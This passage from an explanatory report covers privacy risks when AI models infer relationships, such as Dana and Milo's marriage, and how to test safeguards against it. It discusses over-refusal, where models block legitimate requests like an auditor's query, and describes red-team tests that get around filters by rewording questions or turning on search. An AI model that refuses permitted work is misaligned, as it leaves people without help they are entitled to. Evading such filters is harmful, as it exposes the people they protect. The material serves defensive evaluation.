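Photos can reveal relationships even without captions. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) marked two people at a time in 454 photos and asked four models to choose among six labels, including friends, family, couple and no relationship. The models were right 67.5% to 73.1% of the time, while always answering "professional" would have been right 36% of the time. After the researchers anonymised the faces, the models' accuracy fell to between 4.1% and 5.8%.

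Those low scores are hard to interpret. About 21% of the pairs had no relationship, so a model that always answered "no relationship" would have scored about 21%. The models must usually have given a wrong answer or none, perhaps because they wouldn't classify people without recognisable faces. The test also specified which people the program should protect, so it didn't show whether the program would detect a revealing pair on its own.

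VeilLens takes extra steps when it hides locations. One model lists the clues in a photo, other programs find and repaint them, and the first model checks the result and looks for clues it missed. In a test on 100 street photos, the share that an attacking model could locate to within a kilometre fell from 29% to 13% after one round, 8% after two and 5% after three. Any rewriting tool should have a similar loop, since one pass rarely catches everything. These edits can spoil a picture, and a family photo loses much of its value without faces. But in the researchers' small user study, which mainly involved locations, people chose the protected image in 106 of 150 comparisons.

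### When other people supply the evidence

Dana could delete every post and still appear in the charity's newsletter. Milo's race result and anything their friends had written would also remain. Contact lists add more evidence. According to *AI model training on conversation data*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI keeps information from the address books users connect, including details of people who don't use its services.

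An assessor can test whether deleting Dana's own posts would help by running the system without them. If it still reports the link, Dana needs help from the people who hold the other evidence. The charity could change the line in its newsletter and start asking people before naming them together. But Dana may have to explain why the line matters, which could reveal the link to the editor.

### Hiding connections in a network

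In the earlier example, Dana and Milo's three shared contacts gave them an Adamic–Adar score of about 1.5. If Dana removes her connection to the person with only three contacts, she and Milo no longer share that contact and the score falls to 0.59. Removing the person with 500 contacts would lower it only to 1.34.

In *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms* (2018), Waniek, Zhou and colleagues developed this idea into a general method for removing the connections that most expose the links someone wants to hide. They also tried adding connections to make other pairs look more closely linked, so that the hidden pair would fall in the ranking. They tested both approaches on calls among 248,763 phone customers, with one hidden link and ten changes. Removing connections worked, but adding them helped much less.

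The same researchers proved that finding the best set of changes is computationally hard for nine common scores, so their method looks for a good set instead. *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks* (Zhou, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) showed that it is feasible to compute the best deletions for a single link if the score depends only on the pair's shared contacts and how many contacts people have. For some scores that use the whole network, the problem is hard even for one link.

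The method burdens the people it protects, because the most revealing mutual contact is often a close friend. It also works only against someone who sees the altered network. The company that runs the network may still have the old connections, and a language model can infer the relationship from the newsletter without using the network. A test should therefore recalculate several different scores after the change, then give a model the available text and ask how the two people know each other.

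### Training a model to decline

A developer can train a model to decline to reveal a link, which protects people from having a true one exposed, or to abstain when the evidence doesn't settle whether there is a link, which protects them from a false claim. The training examples need to include both kinds of case, along with questions the model should answer. Without those answerable questions, the model may learn to refuse whenever a question contains two names.

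Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the request. Yan and colleagues note that requests to infer personal attributes look harmless, and that models don't refuse them as they would a request for bomb-making instructions. The Enron request also looked harmless, since it didn't mention affairs. A model might refuse a request to name Dana's partner but still include Milo in a summary of Dana's week.

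A model also has to notice when people other than the user are affected. In tests by Hussain and colleagues, the two largest Qwen models correctly judged 91% to 96% of the proposed disclosures inappropriate. But every disclosure in the test was inappropriate, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. The 72-billion-parameter model correctly named the other people affected only 61% to 64% of the time, which suggests that it often judged a disclosure inappropriate without identifying who else it affected.

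The test also asked models for their opinion without giving them anything to send. Hussain and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' answers to privacy questions didn't reliably predict how the models acted as agents. An assessor should therefore give an agent an ordinary task, such as writing a team update from invented emails, and check whether the update mentions Dana and Milo.

Refusals can also block legitimate requests. An auditor may need to know that an official's spouse owns a contractor, and Dana may want help planning a wedding with Milo. Tests of refusal should include requests like these.

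### Removing a learned link

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a particular fact from a model without retraining it from the start. To remove the fact that Dana and Milo are married, a developer could train the model until it was unlikely to answer "Milo" to the question "Who is Dana's spouse?"

But the model may also have learned that Rosa is Dana's mother-in-law and that Milo is Rosa's only child. Anyone who asks about both facts can work out that Dana and Milo are married, and the model may work it out too. In the experiments with invented couples, models that had learned two facts separately usually combined them correctly when they could write out their reasoning. To prevent this inference, the developer would also have to remove one of the facts about Rosa, although nobody had complained about it. Removing more facts also risks damaging what the model knows about other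 people.

The tester should therefore ask about the marriage in many wordings, since WikiMem found far more memorised facts when success with any one wording was enough to count. They should then ask for each fact from which the marriage follows. Finally, they should check facts that unlearning should leave intact, such as Milo's job and other couples' marriages. They should run all three checks with search turned off, then repeat them with it on, because a model can look up what it has unlearned.

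### What company policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". They also ban using OpenAI's services to infer sensitive attributes when evaluating or classifying people. A search for gay couples among a company's staff would clearly break these rules. It's less clear whether a link inferred from three public pages counts as "private", because the policy doesn't define it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, includes a general commitment to protect people's privacy in their interactions with AI.

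Anthropic's rules for agents come closer to describing an inferred link. *Using agents according to our usage policy* bars users from having agents gather or study people's details to profile them by "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances". A relationship is surely a personal circumstance. A version of the company's general policy that ConductAtlas captured in March 2026 also banned "sharing personal information without consent or accessing private data unlawfully". The current policy is dated November 12, 2026, so an assessor should check whether it still contains that clause.

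The two companies' rules overlap a good deal. OpenAI's rule depends on authorisation, which raises the question of whether Dana can authorise a search that also exposes Milo. Anthropic's rule for agents covers compiling a profile even from publicly available information.

These are rules for users, and they don't show what a model will do when someone breaks them. In Futurism's test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused requests for private individuals' addresses, while Grok supplied them. An assessor should test the model in the product it will run in, and repeat the test when the model or the policy changes.

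### Checks in the product

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model can't retrain it, but can control what reaches the user.

| Safeguard | How it works | Cost to legitimate use | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show sources | Each relationship claim links to the passage behind it | Opening the source may expose more private details | Remove the passage and see whether the claim disappears |
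| Require evidence | The product withholds a relationship unless a source states it or independent sources support it | Auditors miss some true links | Supply the line about the garden and expect "cannot tell" |
| Log bulk lookups | The product counts the pairs of people examined and alerts a reviewer | The log records who asked about whom | Submit 200 invented pairs, first together and then across several accounts |
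| Correct by meaning | A complaint blocks the disputed claim in any wording | It may suppress true statements about namesakes | Ask 20 reworded questions, then ask about a namesake |

Showing a source helps only if people read it critically. When annotators in the GraphProfiler study saw random posts, they judged a third of the time that the posts supported the answer. A product should therefore check whether the passage states the relationship and, if it doesn't, label the relationship as an inference.

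Counting requests can also miss a bulk search. A manager who uploads a whole mailbox and asks "Who here is close to whom?" makes one request, but the model may compare thousands of pairs of people. The operator should log the number of pairs compared, and limit who can read the log and how long it is kept.

Corrections need the most care. If a filter blocks only the sentence "Dana is married to Milo", the product can still answer "Who is Milo's wife?" or call Dana "Rosa's daughter-in-law". The filter has to identify the two people and the claimed relationship, then check the answer before the user sees it. It also has to use the same refusal for everyone, because a message such as "Dana has asked us not to discuss Milo" would reveal almost as much as the original answer.

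### A before-and-after test

The following test works for any of these safeguards and exposes nobody, because all the people in it are invented.

1. Create 100 pairs with an undisclosed link and scatter the clues across their own posts and other people's. Create 400 unlinked pairs, and make at least 100 of them look linked by giving them a shared house, surname or routine.
2. Write 100 legitimate questions, including some about openly announced marriages and an official's declared spouse.
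3. Write five versions of every question and keep two from the people who built the safeguard. Decide in advance what counts as a leak, including hints and refusals that give the link away.
4. Run everything twice with the safeguard off, to see how much the results vary by chance, and then once with it on.
5. Count a link as leaked if any version of the question reveals it. Count false links and wrongful refusals in the same way.
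6. Ask someone who knows how the safeguard works to try to get around it, using a new set of invented people.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| Result | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed links leaked, out of 100 | 62 | 18 |
| False links stated, out of 400 unlinked pairs | 20 | 6 |
| Legitimate questions refused, out of 100 | 3 | 15 |

The safeguard prevented 44 of the 62 leaks. But precision in the test hardly changed, going from 76% to 75%, so the system reported fewer links but was no better at telling true ones from false ones. The 12 extra refusals might be acceptable in a general chatbot, but they could make the system useless in an anti-corruption office if they all concerned officials' declared spouses. The operator should set a limit for each count before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to accept any result.

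Even if the system leaked none of the 100 links, its true leak rate could be as high as about 3%. Anyone testing another company's product should get permission first, because OpenAI, for example, prohibits unsolicited safety testing.

### What an affected person can do

If Dana learns that a chatbot has linked her to Milo, she should first save the question, the full answer, any sources shown, the date, and the names of the product and model. If someone else received the answer, she should ask them for a screenshot.

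Next, Dana should look for the source. If the answer cites a page, the page's publisher may agree to change it, which could also stop other systems from finding the clue. If the answer cites nothing, Dana can ask the provider where the information came from. Dana should avoid pasting private messages into the chatbot to prove it wrong, since that gives the provider more information about both people.

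Dana can then ask the provider for a correction, or for deletion where the law allows it. ConductAtlas' *Sensitive data inference from user inputs* reports that OpenAI takes users' requests through a Privacy Request Form. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who don't use its products, and Dana should start there if the answer appeared in someone else's chat. Dana should attach the saved record and ask the company to check other wordings too. If the link is true, Dana should object to its disclosure rather than call it false. Dana should also consider whether the request would confirm the link to people who didn't know about it.

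Correcting the chatbot won't change what a manager who has already read its answer believes. Dana may also have to write to the manager and ask whom the manager told.

If the link could lead a violent former partner to Dana's home, safety comes first. Dana should call the emergency services if the danger is immediate, and otherwise contact a domestic-violence service or the police, using a device the former partner can't monitor. An adviser can help Dana decide whether to warn Milo, whose address may be the one exposed, and judge whether asking a website to remove a page would alert the former partner.
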